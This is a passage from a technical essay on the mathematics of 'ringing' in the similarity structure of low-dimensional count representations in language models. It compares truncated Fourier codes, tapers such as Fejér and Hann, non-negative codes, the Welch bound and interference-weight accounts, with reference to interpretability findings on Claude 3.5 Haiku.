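The error changes sign between 8 and 9 steps, just after 31 and just after 60, which is the minimum of three changes. We can check the lowest point by setting the slope of the cosine formula to zero, which gives cos φ = −0.413/(4 × 0.374) = −0.276, an angle of 106 degrees, or 44 steps. At the opposite point the formula gives 0.213 − 0.413 + 0.374 = 0.17.

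The main lobe is also wider. Values 15 steps apart had a cosine of 0 in the target and now have a cosine of 0.66. The similarity first reaches zero at 31 steps, about twice as far out as in the original band.

The vectors themselves are easy to write down. The value at angle φ on the circle has the five coordinates

(0.46, 0.64 cos φ, 0.64 sin φ, 0.61 cos 2φ, 0.61 sin 2φ)

A curve with these coordinates goes once around a circle in its second and third coordinates while it goes twice around another in its fourth and fifth. Rotating the first circle by 2.4 degrees and the second by 4.8 degrees moves every value one step along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues prove more generally that a linear map can slide the truncated curve along itself, because shifting all the values by one leaves a circulant matrix unchanged and so maps the space of its top eigenvectors to itself. They point out that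 a generic curve with the same amount of bending has no such map.

The truncated matrix is the best approximation before we rescale the vectors back to length 1, but not necessarily afterwards. If we require unit length from the start and choose new strengths for the same five waves, the best choice adds about 15.9 to each kept eigenvalue so that they sum to 150. The lowest cosine then becomes −0.23 instead of −0.22, so the order of the two steps hardly matters here.

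Subtracting the average vector changes the cosines far more. On a circle, it removes the constant wave and leaves 0.194 cos φ + 0.175 cos 2φ. After rescaling, the lowest cosine falls to −0.55, and the cosine at the opposite point is −0.05 instead of 0.17. An analyst who subtracts the average would therefore see a much deeper trough and no positive stripe in the same code.

### Why some profiles do not ring

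By contrast, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) profile with a standard deviation of 25 steps and its tails wrapped round the circle has eigenvalues of 62.7, 36.2 (twice), 7.0 (twice) and 0.45 (twice), with the rest below 0.01. Rank 5 keeps 99.4 per cent of their total. At that rank, the similarity falls steadily to 0.03 at the opposite point and never goes negative.

At rank 5, a narrower Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 steps, about as wide as the triangle, rings just as much as the triangle does. The difference between corners and smoothness therefore doesn't explain why the triangle rings and the wider Gaussian does not. The following profiles, all cut to rank 5, differ mainly in how large the eigenvalues still are at the cut.

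| Profile | Largest eigenvalue | First one dropped | Share kept | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle reaching 15 steps | 15.0 | 11.1 | 47% | −0.22 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 6 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 47% | −0.22 |
| Exponential, shrinking by a factor of e every 10 steps | 20.0 | 7.8 | 52% | −0.12 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 25 | 62.7 | 0.45 | 99.4% | 0.03 |

The wide Gaussian also gives negative cosines if we cut its matrix to a low enough rank. At rank 3, the first eigenvalue dropped is 7.0, and the cosine at the opposite point falls to −0.07. Ringing therefore depends on the rank as well as the profile, and it appears when the cut drops eigenvalues that are still large.

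Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential profile describes how often the names of months, and of years, occur near each other in text. On a circle, its eigenvalues for the faster waves fall roughly as one over the square of the number of cycles, much more slowly than a Gaussian's. But their theory assumes that the word vectors have enough dimensions to hold every non-zero eigenvalue, so the vectors reproduce the statistics exactly. The coordinates along the principal components are still waves, so the curve ripples even without truncation, but the similarities decay as they do in the data. Ripples in the curve alone are therefore not evidence that a model has too few dimensions.

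Negative similarities alone do not establish ringing, because subtracting the average vector lowers all the similarities together. Subtracting the average vector from the wide Gaussian after the cut to rank 5 lowers the cosine at the opposite point to −0.68, with no rebound along the way.

### Comparison with the Gibbs phenomenon

A partial Fourier series overshoots at a jump, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. Gurnee and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an example of ringing. But their similarity matrix has a peak rather than a jump, and a partial Fourier series behaves differently at a peak.

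Carslaw (1925), in *A Historical Note on Gibbs' Phenomenon in Fourier's Series and Integrals*, set out to correct the history of this effect. Henry Wilbraham, a Cambridge graduate, described it in 1848 for a wave that alternates between two levels, and his diagrams show that he understood how the curves behave. Carslaw found that Wilbraham's paper had attracted little attention until a German encyclopedia article quoted it in 1914. In 1874 Paul du Bois-Reymond would have stated the result in full but for a mistake about the values that one integral can take. In 1899 the physicist J. Willard Gibbs pointed out that the partial sums for a sawtooth wave overshoot the ends of its jumps. Maxime Bôcher, who like Gibbs believed the effect was a new discovery, proved in 1906 that it also occurs at the jumps of other functions, and named it after Gibbs.

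NIST's *Exponential, Logarithmic, Sine, and Cosine Integrals*, part of the US standards institute's online reference on mathematical functions, works through a similar example. The series

sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + (sin 5*x*)/5 + …

converges to π/4 for *x* between 0 and π and to −π/4 for *x* between −π and 0. With *N* terms, the sum first peaks at *x* = π/(2*N*), where it overshoots π/4 by about 18 per cent. It then dips about 10 per cent below π/4 at *x* = π/*N*. As *N* grows, these places move towards the jump, but the overshoot and the dip do not shrink to nothing. The full jump is twice π/4, so the overshoot is about 9 per cent of the jump. Cook (2020), in *Gibbs phenomenon*, gives the exact fraction as

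(1/π) ∫₀^π (sin *t*)/*t* d*t* − 1/2 = 0.0894898…

The triangular band has no jump, and its ringing fades as the rank rises:

| Rank | Share of eigenvalues kept | Lowest cosine | Distance at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | −0.32 | 75 |
| 5 | 47% | −0.22 | 44 |
| 7 | 62% | −0.17 | 32 |
| 9 | 73% | −0.13 | 26 |
| 11 | 81% | −0.09 | 22 |
| 13 | 86% | −0.05 | 20 |
| 17 | 90% | −0.01 | 20 |

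Beyond rank 17, truncation no longer keeps the waves in order of frequency, because the largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the waves with 14 cycles rather than those with nine.

The fading also occurs for similarity curves other than triangles. A similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and on a circle they add up to *n* times *s*(0), which is *n* for unit vectors. Since a cosine always lies between -1 and 1, the error at any distance is at most the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by *n*. For the triangle at rank 5 this bound is 0.53, and the error reaches it at distance zero. For the wide Gaussian the bound is 0.006. Adding dimensions brings the bound down to zero, and it applies at every distance, so the overshoot cannot stay at a fixed height. This argument does not apply to the series for NIST's wave, because its coefficients, 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, have no finite sum.

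A model that represents closely spaced values cannot have a jump in its similarities, because similarity can drop only so sharply when neighbouring vectors almost coincide. Choosing a flat band as the target would not avoid this limit, because the best approximation has to leave out the negative eigenvalues however many dimensions it has.

The ringing of a similarity matrix is therefore better described as the sidelobes of a truncated narrow peak. In the extreme case each value resembles only itself, and all the eigenvalues are equal. Keeping the five slowest waves then gives

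(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5

whose lowest value is −0.25, at about 43 or 44 steps out of 150. The triangle's −0.22 at 44 steps is close to this, because a band that reaches 15 steps is already too narrow for five waves to resolve. On a very finely divided circle, adding more waves to an infinitely narrow peak brings the lowest value to about −0.22 of the peak, and there it stays. This is the nearest thing to a persistent overshoot in the present setting, and it is directly related to Gibbs's. Cutting the series of any function replaces each of its values with a weighted average over the whole circle, in which the weights follow this peak and its sidelobes. Across a jump, the sidelobes add up to the 9 per cent overshoot.

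A taper that gradually weakens the faster waves also reduces both effects. But for a peak of fixed width, adding dimensions reduces ringing too. Ringing persists as dimensions increase only if the peak also narrows.

If a model sharpens its count without using more dimensions, the sidelobes should grow, because narrowing the band spreads the eigenvalues over more waves and the same cut then drops a larger share of them. Gurnee and colleagues compared probes trained after each of the first four layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the central peak narrowed from layer to layer while the secondary peaks rose. This agrees with the prediction, provided the number of dimensions in use stayed about the same. The effect of adding dimensions depends more on what is held fixed. In their particle simulation, which replaces the least-squares target with forces between points, more dimensions produced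 more ringing.

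## What would suppress the ringing, and at what cost

A code can keep the same five or six waves and stop ringing if it gives the faster waves less weight than the slower ones. This taper needs no extra dimensions, because it only shrinks the coordinates along the faster waves. However, it also widens the main lobe, which makes neighbouring values harder to tell apart.

### What a sharp cut does to the profile

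Suppose a cut keeps the waves with up to *K* cycles around the circle, so that *K* = 2 in five dimensions. It multiplies each eigenvalue by 1 up to *K* cycles and by 0 beyond, and a plot of these multipliers against frequency has the shape of a box. Each eigenvalue is itself a sum over the similarity profile,

λₚ = Σ *s*(*e*) cos(2π*pe*/*n*)

with *e* running once around the circle. If we put this into the truncated series and collect everything that multiplies each *s*(*e*), the new similarity at distance *d* is

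(1/*n*) Σ *s*(*e*) *D*(2π(*d* − *e*)/*n*), where *D*(φ) = 1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ + … + 2 cos *K*φ

So each new similarity is a weighted average of the old ones, with weights that depend on the distance between them. This kind of averaging is convolution, and *D* is the Dirichlet kernel. To get a shorter formula for it, multiply by sin(φ/2) and use the identity

2 sin(φ/2) cos *p*φ = sin((*p* + ½)φ) − sin((*p* − ½)φ)

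Almost all the terms cancel, which leaves

*D*(φ) = sin((*K* + ½)φ) / sin(φ/2)

The kernel has a peak of height 2*K* + 1, falls to zero at 360°/(2*K* + 1), which is 72° in five dimensions, and then alternates in sign. Because some of the weights are negative, an average of positive similarities can be below zero.

### Spectral leakage

A box over the counts has the same effect on frequencies. A character count runs from 1 to, say, 150, and restricting a wave to that range multiplies it by a box. This time the Dirichlet kernel blurs the spectrum, so one frequency spreads over several. Harris (1978), in *On the Use of Windows for Harmonic Analysis*, calls this spectral leakage. Fourier analysis treats the data as one period of an endlessly repeating sequence, and a wave that doesn't complete a whole number of cycles jumps where one copy meets the next.

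If a complex wave (cos + i sin) completes 2.5 cycles over the 150 counts, its Fourier components with two and three cycles each hold about 41 per cent of its power. The components with one and four cycles hold 4.5 per cent each, and the others share the remaining tenth. An analyst who finds several frequencies in a curve of counts therefore cannot conclude that the model uses several.

Engineers reduce leakage by multiplying the data by weights that shrink gradually towards both ends of the range. Harris lists more than twenty ways of doing this. The mathematics is the same in both directions, so applying the same weights to the frequencies reduces ringing.

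### The standard tapers

Fejér's remedy was to average. As Harris tells it, Fejér found the partial sums of Fourier series to be poor numerical approximations and noticed that their oscillations partly cancel. Averaging the sums that stop at 0, 1, …, *K* cycles gives the wave with *p* cycles a weight of 1 − *p*/(*K* + 1), so the weights fall in a straight line. The resulting Fejér kernel is

[sin((*K* + 1)φ/2) / sin(φ/2)]² / (*K* + 1)

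This is the formula for the eigenvalues of a triangular band, with distance and frequency swapped, so it is never negative. A band without negative similarities therefore cannot gain any.

The Lanczos factors fall more slowly at first. *Linear-scaling electronic structure theory* (2017) gives them as powers of (sin *x*)/*x*, with *x* proportional to *p*. In their basic form, *x* = π*p*/(*K* + 1). The Hann taper uses the weights ½ + ½ cos(π*p*/(*K* + 1)). Harris explains it as the sum of three Dirichlet kernels, one at the centre and two of half the size on its first zeros, with sidelobes that largely cancel. The reason to use a Gaussian taper is that it has the smallest joint spread in distance and frequency of any function, although a limited number of waves cuts off its tails.

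The figures below are for many waves. Those for equal, Fejér and Gaussian weights come from Harris, who gives sidelobes in decibels. The other two come from summing the kernels directly.

| Weights | Highest sidelobe, as a share of the peak | Width at half height, relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (sharp cut) | 22% | 1 |
| Lanczos | 5% | 1.43 |
| Fejér | 5% | 1.47 |
| Gaussian | 0.8% | 1.54 |
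| Hann | 3% | 1.65 |

The highest sidelobe is negative for the Lanczos factors and positive for Fejér's weights. The Gaussian in this table, which Harris cuts off at 2.5 standard deviations, does better than Hann on both measures. But its tails end in a small jump, so its distant sidelobes only halve with each doubling of distance, while Hann's fall to an eighth.

Physicists have a clear reason to accept a wider peak, because cutting a series off sharply can make the density of states negative, which is physically impossible. They often need this density, which describes how many energy levels a material has near each energy. *The Kernel Polynomial Method* (Weiße, Wellein and colleagues, 2006) reconstructs such quantities from truncated series of polynomials, which become cosines after a change of variable. According to *Linear-scaling electronic structure theory*, the Jackson kernel keeps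 the density from going negative while widening the peak as little as possible. Lanczos factors don't guarantee a nonnegative density, but *Solving large-scale interior eigenvalue problems to investigate the vibrational properties* (2019) notes that they allow steeper edges.

### The comparison in five dimensions

Few-dimensional codes have too few waves for Harris's figures to apply exactly, but five dimensions are easy to work out. Take again the extreme case in which each value resembles only itself, where the sharp cut gives the cosines

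(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5

The similarity falls to half its peak by 44°, reaches its minimum of −0.25 at 104°, and then rises to 0.2 at the opposite point.

Fejér's weights are 1 for the constant, ⅔ for the waves with one cycle and ⅓ for those with two. Since cos 2φ = 2 cos²φ − 1, the cosines become

(1 + (4/3) cos φ + (2/3) cos 2φ)/3 = (4/9)(cos φ + ½)²

This falls to half its height at 56° and reaches zero at 120° without going negative, then rises to 0.11 at the opposite point.

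The weights change only the relative sizes of the coordinates. Each coordinate scales with the square root of its weight, so the sharp cut's vector is (0.45, 0.63 cos φ, 0.63 sin φ, 0.63 cos 2φ, 0.63 sin 2φ) and Fejér's is (0.58, 0.67 cos φ, 0.67 sin φ, 0.47 cos 2φ, 0.47 sin 2φ). A linear map can still slide either curve along itself by rotating each cosine-sine pair separately.

| Weights for one and two cycles | Lowest cosine | Cosine at 180° | Half height | Distance between neighbours |
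|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (sharp cut) | −0.25 | 0.20 | 44° | 1 |
| 0.83, 0.41 (Lanczos) | −0.07 | 0.05 | 54° | 0.84 |
| 0.67, 0.33 (Fejér) | 0 | 0.11 | 56° | 0.82 |
| 0.71, 0.25 (Gaussian) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.75, 0.25 (Hann) | −0.02 | 0 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.67, 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 66° | 0.71 |

The last column compares the distance between the vectors for adjacent values with the same distance in the sharp-cut code. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.2 cycles, and its weights almost equal Jackson's weights of 1/√2 and ¼.

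Harris criticises the Fejér kernel because its zeros coincide in pairs, which makes the similarity zero at fewer angles than it could be. In five dimensions, both zeros are at 120°. Hann's weights give (cos φ + 1)(cos φ + ½)/3, which moves one zero to 180°. This removes the rebound there but introduces a very shallow trough.

The last row has no rebound. Its cosines are ((1 + cos φ)/2)², which fall steadily from 1 to 0. With these five waves, no profile that falls steadily without going negative has a narrower peak. Removing the ringing completely therefore reduces the distance between neighbours by about 29 per cent and widens the main lobe by half.

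Subtracting the average vector removes these benefits. For Fejér's code, the lowest cosine is then −0.5, at 120°, and the cosine at the opposite point is −0.33.

### Which weights training would favour

The sharp cut gives the smallest squared error in the similarities, by Eckart and Young's theorem. Harris notes that the partial sum of a series likewise has the smallest mean-square error, and that approximations of this kind tend to oscillate. For the triangular band reaching 15 steps, at rank 5, applying Fejér's weights raises the lowest cosine from −0.22 to 0.02 but increases the total squared error from 512 to 712. It also raises the cosine between values 15 steps apart, which should be unrelated, from 0.66 to 0.77.

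A taper also makes adjacent counts harder to separate. For nearby values on a circle, the squared distance between their unit vectors is proportional to the average squared frequency of the waves, weighted by each wave's share of the squared length. Moving weight to the faster waves increases this distance. But separating adjacent counts cannot be the only goal, because the best code would then put all its weight on the waves with two cycles and give opposite values the same vector.

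Penalizing false matches can favour a taper, but only if distant errors matter more than near ones. Suppose a later step in the network treats two values as equal whenever their cosine exceeds 0.15. With the sharp cut, values match if they lie within 63° of the correct value or within 17° of the opposite point, a total of about 159° of the circle. With Fejér's weights, they match if they lie within 85° of the correct value, a total of 171°. The taper removes the distant false matches but adds a larger number of near ones. The trough at −0.25 does no harm in either case, because the step treats all similarities below the threshold alike.

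Some computations don't depend on how the waves are weighted. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best linear readout of a position from a limited number of waves computes a truncated Fourier series of the position. Such a readout can multiply each wave by any factor, so a taper doesn't affect the result unless there is noise, in which case shrinking the fast waves makes them harder to recover. An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens, could likewise apply its own taper to a code that rings.

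This comparison depends entirely on the penalty one assumes, and we can only guess which penalty a language model's training imposes. In line-breaking, an error of two characters near the margin can put a word on the wrong line, which suggests that a narrow main lobe is valuable. But nobody has derived the weights on the waves from the training objective.

The particle simulation by Gurnee and colleagues at least shows that ringing does not require a squared-error loss. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The resulting similarities have two rings. The repulsion continues after two vectors reach right angles, so it directly pushes their similarity below zero. A force that stopped at right angles would better test whether the shortage of dimensions is enough by itself to cause ringing.

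There is experimental evidence that building a taper into a transformer can help it. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, used rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by angles proportional to a token's position. This makes the attention score between two tokens a sum of cosine waves in the distance between them. They wanted to weaken the slowest waves, which do not complete a cycle within the training texts and so behave unpredictably on longer ones. Their analysis shows that deleting these waves outright adds an oscillation that fades only in proportion to one over the distance, so they reduced the waves' weights gradually along a cosine curve.

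The models were trained on texts of 64,000 tokens and tested on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks. At that length, the unmodified embedding scored 11.1 on summarisation, the sharp cut 6.9 and the taper 30.9. On question answering, they scored 7.7, 10.3 and 15.1 respectively. The taper has a large advantage, but it also keeps part of the slow waves that the sharp cut deletes, so the scores do not isolate the effect of ringing. The cut is also at the opposite end of the spectrum from the one in a count representation. The weights were a design choice, so the experiment does not show whether training would find a taper unaided.

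### Codes without negative numbers

Another way to suppress ringing is to forbid negative activations. Neurons in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, and many respond only to a small part of the range they help represent. Place cells in the rat hippocampus, for example, fire when the rat is in particular locations. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (2018), Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues asked whether such localised responses follow from preserving similarity.

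Sengupta and colleagues started from the problem that leads to truncation, in which a network's outputs have to reproduce the inner products of its inputs as closely as possible in fewer dimensions. They then required every output to be zero or positive, and subtracted a threshold α from the input similarities. If two inputs are less similar than α, the target for their outputs' inner product is negative. Non-negative vectors can't have a negative inner product, so the closest they can get is zero, which requires the two inputs to activate entirely different neurons.

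For a simplified version of this objective, with a limit on the length of each output vector, they solved the case of inputs evenly spaced on a ring. In the optimum, each neuron's response *u* has to satisfy a condition of the form

μ *u*(θ) = [average over θ′ of (cos(θ − θ′) − α) *u*(θ′)]₊

where μ is a positive constant and the bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. If *u* is a symmetric bump, the average is a cosine centred on the bump, minus a constant. Cutting off its negative part gives

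*u* = *A*[cos φ − cos ψ]₊

where φ is now the angle from the neuron's preferred position and *A* sets the height. The neuron responds within an angle ψ on either side and is silent elsewhere. A threshold of zero gives ψ = 90°, and a threshold of about 0.45 narrows it to 60°. Copies of this bump, shifted around the ring, cover all the values. Two values more than 2ψ apart have no active neuron in common, so their similarity is exactly zero and there are no sidelobes.

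But this solution also removes the limit on dimensions. Sengupta and colleagues leave the rank free to make the problem convex, and their construction uses one neuron for each distinct shift of the bump, so a ring of 150 values would use 150 neurons. Their result therefore describes what non-negativity does when neurons are plentiful, not when a count has to fit into five or six dimensions.

Five non-negative coordinates are enough to remove the ringing. One such code places five values, 72° apart, on the five coordinate axes and joins each axis to the next by a quarter of a circle. Every other value then has two positive coordinates and three zeros. As two values move apart, their cosine falls steadily to zero and stays there. The whole curve is 450° long, compared with 509° for the sharp cut and 416° for Fejér's code, so neighbouring values are on average further apart than with Fejér's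 weights. But the resolution is uneven, because similarity falls to one half after 48° for a value on an axis and only after 72° for one halfway between two axes. The curve also has a corner at each axis, and no linear map slides it along itself by a single count, the operation that Gurnee and colleagues found in the line-breaking task.

Non-negativity alone does not guarantee single bumps. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* applied a non-negative version of PCA to simulated place cells in two dimensions and obtained responses that repeat in a hexagonal grid. It constrained the connection weights from place cells to grid cells to be non-negative, whereas Sengupta and colleagues constrained the outputs, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) used an objective closer to Sengupta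 and colleagues', and its network again learned localised responses, including on a ring with unevenly spaced inputs.

In a transformer, the sign constraint doesn't apply to the residual stream. Its coordinates can be positive or negative and its axes are arbitrary, so nothing there favours bumps over waves. The constraint does apply to some of the features that researchers extract from the stream. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, usually with non-negative strengths. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such features as tiling the representation space and compares them to neurons with localised, overlapping responses.

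Gurnee and colleagues found both localised bumps and ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ten features respond to successive ranges of the character count, and for most counts two of them are active. The bumps are in how strongly each feature's direction contributes, while the ringing is in the similarities between those directions, which reflect the angles between them. Because the extraction method forbids negative strengths, localised features are weak evidence that the model's own code is non-negative.

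## How much distant values must overlap when dimensions are few

The Welch bound, a result from communications engineering, shows that 150 values in six dimensions must overlap substantially however a model arranges them. Unlike rank-*k* truncation, it doesn't assume that training approximates a particular similarity matrix. But it constrains only the size of the overlaps, not their sign, so it cannot by itself explain why similarity turns negative and then recovers.

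### The Welch bound

The Welch bound is a lower limit of 1/*d* on the average squared cosine between *n* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, taken over all *n*² ordered pairs, including each vector with itself. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009) derive it from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*. They report that L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for designing sets of signals in multichannel communications.

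The Gram matrix has at most *d* non-zero eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d. They add up to *n*, because every diagonal entry is 1. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which we can split into two parts:

λ₁² + … + λ_d² = *n*²/*d* + [(λ₁ − *n*/*d*)² + … + (λ_d − *n*/*d*)²]

The bracket cannot be negative, so the sum is at least *n*²/*d*, and dividing by *n*² gives the bound. The bracket is zero only if all *d* eigenvalues equal *n*/*d*. Mathematicians call a set of vectors with this property a tight frame. The average squared component of its vectors is 1/*d* along every direction of the space. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the same condition for real and complex vectors.

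For 150 values in six dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.167. A value and its seven nearest neighbours on either side account for 15 of the 150 entries in a row of the cosine matrix. Even if all 15 cosines were 1, they would contribute only 15/150 = 0.10 to the average. The other 135 entries must contribute the remaining 0.067, so their squares average at least 0.067/0.9 = 0.074, which gives a root mean square cosine of at least 0.27 between values more than seven positions apart.

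This estimate is generous because it assumes a cosine of 1 between neighbouring values, which would make them indistinguishable. If similarity instead falls in equal steps and reaches zero at the eighth neighbour, the band contributes only 0.036, and the figure for the other values rises to 0.38. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance of the count vectors. If the vectors have equal lengths, spreading the other 5 per cent over many more dimensions could lower the estimate from 0.27 to about 0.24.

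Overlaps are much smaller when vectors can use the whole residual stream. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines four families of open models, looking at the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between tokens' vectors was roughly one over the width of the stream. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a root mean square cosine of about 0.016.

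### Why the bound does not settle the sign

Cosines of 0.27 and −0.27 have the same square, so a broad positive tail can satisfy the bound as well as ringing can. For the five-dimensional codes in the previous two sections, the minimum total overlap is 0.2.

| Code | Average squared cosine | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Five waves with equal weights | 0.200 | −0.25 |
| Triangle reaching 15 steps, cut to rank 5 | 0.201 | −0.22 |
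| Fejér's weights | 0.235 | 0 |
| Narrowest peak that falls steadily to zero | 0.273 | 0 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 25, cut to rank 5 | 0.299 | 0.03 |

Equal weights meet the bound exactly because they make all five eigenvalues equal. The truncated triangle comes very close because its five largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. The codes without negative similarities have more total overlap.

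A code that meets the bound exactly must have some negative cosines if it contains more than *d* different vectors. The average of all the cosines is the squared length of the average vector. In a tight frame this is at most 1/*d*, because the square of the average component along any direction cannot exceed the average squared component. So the average cosine is no larger than the average squared cosine. But any cosine between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. If no cosine were negative, every one would have to be 0 or 1, and the 150 values would share just *d* vectors.

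This is only a weak reason to expect ringing. Fejér's weights remove the negative cosines but increase squared overlap by 17 per cent. Negative cosines can also occur without a rebound. When values are spaced evenly round a circle in two dimensions, similarity falls steadily to −1. Minimal overlap also does not guarantee that neighbours are similar. A constant combined with waves of 10 and 20 cycles reaches the minimum of 0.2, but it gives values 15 steps apart the same vector.

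Subtracting the average vector makes some similarities negative in any number of dimensions. If the resulting vectors have equal lengths, the cosines in each row add up to zero. If the cosines in a band add up to 15, the other 135 must average −0.11. In six dimensions, the root mean square of those 135 is at least 0.27, so they must vary around their average with a standard deviation of at least 0.25. The background therefore cannot be flat, but the variation need not form regular stripes.

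Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard loss for predicting tokens could also favour negative overlaps because these reduce interference from unimportant tokens. They did not test this explanation.

### Points that attract and repel

Gurnee and colleagues' particle simulation produces ringing without a target matrix or eigenvectors. Its 100 points on a sphere form a closed loop, so that point 100 is next to point 1. For two points *k* steps apart in the loop and a straight-line distance *r* apart on the sphere, the published force pulling them together is

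(1 − (*k* − 1)/2)/*r* if *k* ≤ *w*

−min(5, 1/*r*)/*r* if *k* > *w*

Here *w* is the width of the attractive zone, and a negative force pushes the points apart. At distances above 0.2, the repulsion is 1/*r*², as between equal electric charges. The program moves the points in small time steps with friction and puts them back on the sphere after each step.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a zone of six attracting neighbours on each side, which they chose to match the typical error of their probes. But in their formula, the attraction falls to zero at three steps and becomes repulsion at four, five and six. Either the formula contains a misprint or only the two nearest neighbours on each side attract.

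The similarities have two rings in six dimensions, but the repulsion itself favours negative values. The energy of two repelling points is 1/*r*, and for unit vectors with cosine *c* the distance is √(2 − 2*c*). For small *c*, the energy is therefore approximately

0.71 (1 + *c*/2 + 3*c*²/8)

If every pair of vectors repelled, lowering the sum of the *c* terms would move the average vector towards zero, and lowering the sum of the *c*² terms would reduce the squared overlap in the Welch bound. Exempting a few neighbours changes this only slightly. The forces therefore push the vectors towards something close to a tight frame centred on the origin, in which some cosines must be negative.

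In three dimensions the points settle on a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note its resemblance to curves that other researchers found for colours, dates and years. One family of such seams has the coordinates

(*a* cos *t* + *b* cos 3*t*, *a* sin *t* − *b* sin 3*t*, 2√(*ab*) sin 2*t*), with *a* + *b* = 1

where *t* runs once round the loop. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the curve stays on the sphere. With *a* = 0.79, *b* = 0.21 and evenly spaced values of *t*, it also uses the three dimensions equally and meets the Welch bound of ⅓.

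The equal-weight Fourier code in three dimensions is a flat circle that meets the same bound. Its cosines, (1 + 2 cos φ)/3, fall steadily to −0.33. The circle is 294° long, in degrees of arc on the sphere. The seam is about 552° long, so its neighbouring values are almost twice as far apart. Averaged over starting points, the seam's cosines fall to −0.43 about a third of the way round and recover to −0.33 at the opposite point.

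The seam can be this long because it lacks a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Such a map needs two dimensions for each nonzero frequency, and the seam combines three frequencies in three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the curves in their simulation generally lack this map, so the simulation reproduces the stripes without a property that the model uses to compare counts.

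Narrowing the attractive zone or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more and increases the ringing. As the number of points grows and the zone shrinks relative to the whole loop, the curve approaches one that fills the sphere. Unlike in truncation, no target fixes the width of the peak, so an extra dimension lets the repulsion push neighbours further apart. The Welch bound also falls as dimensions increase, so more ringing may mean more stripes rather than deeper ones.

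The simulation can also stop at a local optimum. Gurnee and colleagues report that widening the zone and then narrowing it usually fixes this. The problem is worst in three dimensions, where a curve on the sphere's surface tends to cross itself and has no spare dimension to untangle in. They recommend starting with a zone wide enough to produce a great circle, or running the simulation in four dimensions before switching to three.

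### Interference between features

The same overlaps can also be described by treating each count, or each range of counts, as a separate feature that a network can switch on. A network with more features than dimensions has to give them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up part of the others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that features interfere only when they share subspaces, so counts need not interfere with quantities stored at right angles to them.

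Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this with a small network that compresses a list of features *x* and then tries to recover it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x* + *b*)

The columns of *W* are the features' vectors, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first example, 100 features share 20 dimensions. Entry (*i*, *j*) of the features' Gram matrix, *W*ᵀ*W*, gives the effect of feature *j* on the recovered value of feature *i*. Ideally each feature would affect only itself. The unwanted connections between different features are called interference weights.

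Gurnee and colleagues apply this idea to ringing. They argue that with enough dimensions, the features for different ranges of counts could have orthogonal directions. Packing them into fewer dimensions widens the diagonal of the matrix and adds the stripes on either side. In terms of truncation, these same entries are the error left by the missing waves.

Whether these entries are just noise depends on the definition. One of Olah and colleagues' definitions compares the observed weights with ideal ones. If the ideal gives each count a separate direction, even the similarity between 41 and 42 is interference, but if the ideal is banded, so that nearby counts have similar directions, that similarity is part of the design. Their other definition is based on how much the network's loss changes after removing a weight, which requires an experiment. They describe the note as preliminary and ask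 readers to place low confidence in its claims.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran such an experiment on a one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection could only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so a bright stripe in a similarity matrix is poor evidence of either a useful mechanism or a harmful defect.

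Interference can also help when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recover which words appear in a passage. The presence of "December" helped the networks recover "Christmas". Overlap between neighbouring counts could help in the same way if a model's estimate often activates several of them at once.

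Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. Without a ReLU, the best *W*ᵀ*W* keeps the leading principal components and gives them equal weight, as in the equal-weight Fourier codes. With a ReLU, the networks learned the same circular structure when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, because the ReLU can remove the negative interference within a pair. Twelve features in six exact pairs have an average squared cosine of 2/12, which also meets the Welch bound, but their similarities have no band or ringing.

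A count has far more values per dimension than these 12 features do, so it is more like the cases where the network kept the waves. Prieto and colleagues also argue that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the waves because they need smaller weights.

The interference account may not apply if the model stores a few coordinates of the count instead of separate features. Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates value-coding features. In a network trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face), keeping only the sine and cosine coordinates gave 94 per cent accuracy, and removing them gave 3 per cent. The numbers lay on a circle, although no correlations between them in the training data would explain this. In such a code, six coordinates can occupy six dimensions without superposition, and the ringing comes from comparing points on the curve.

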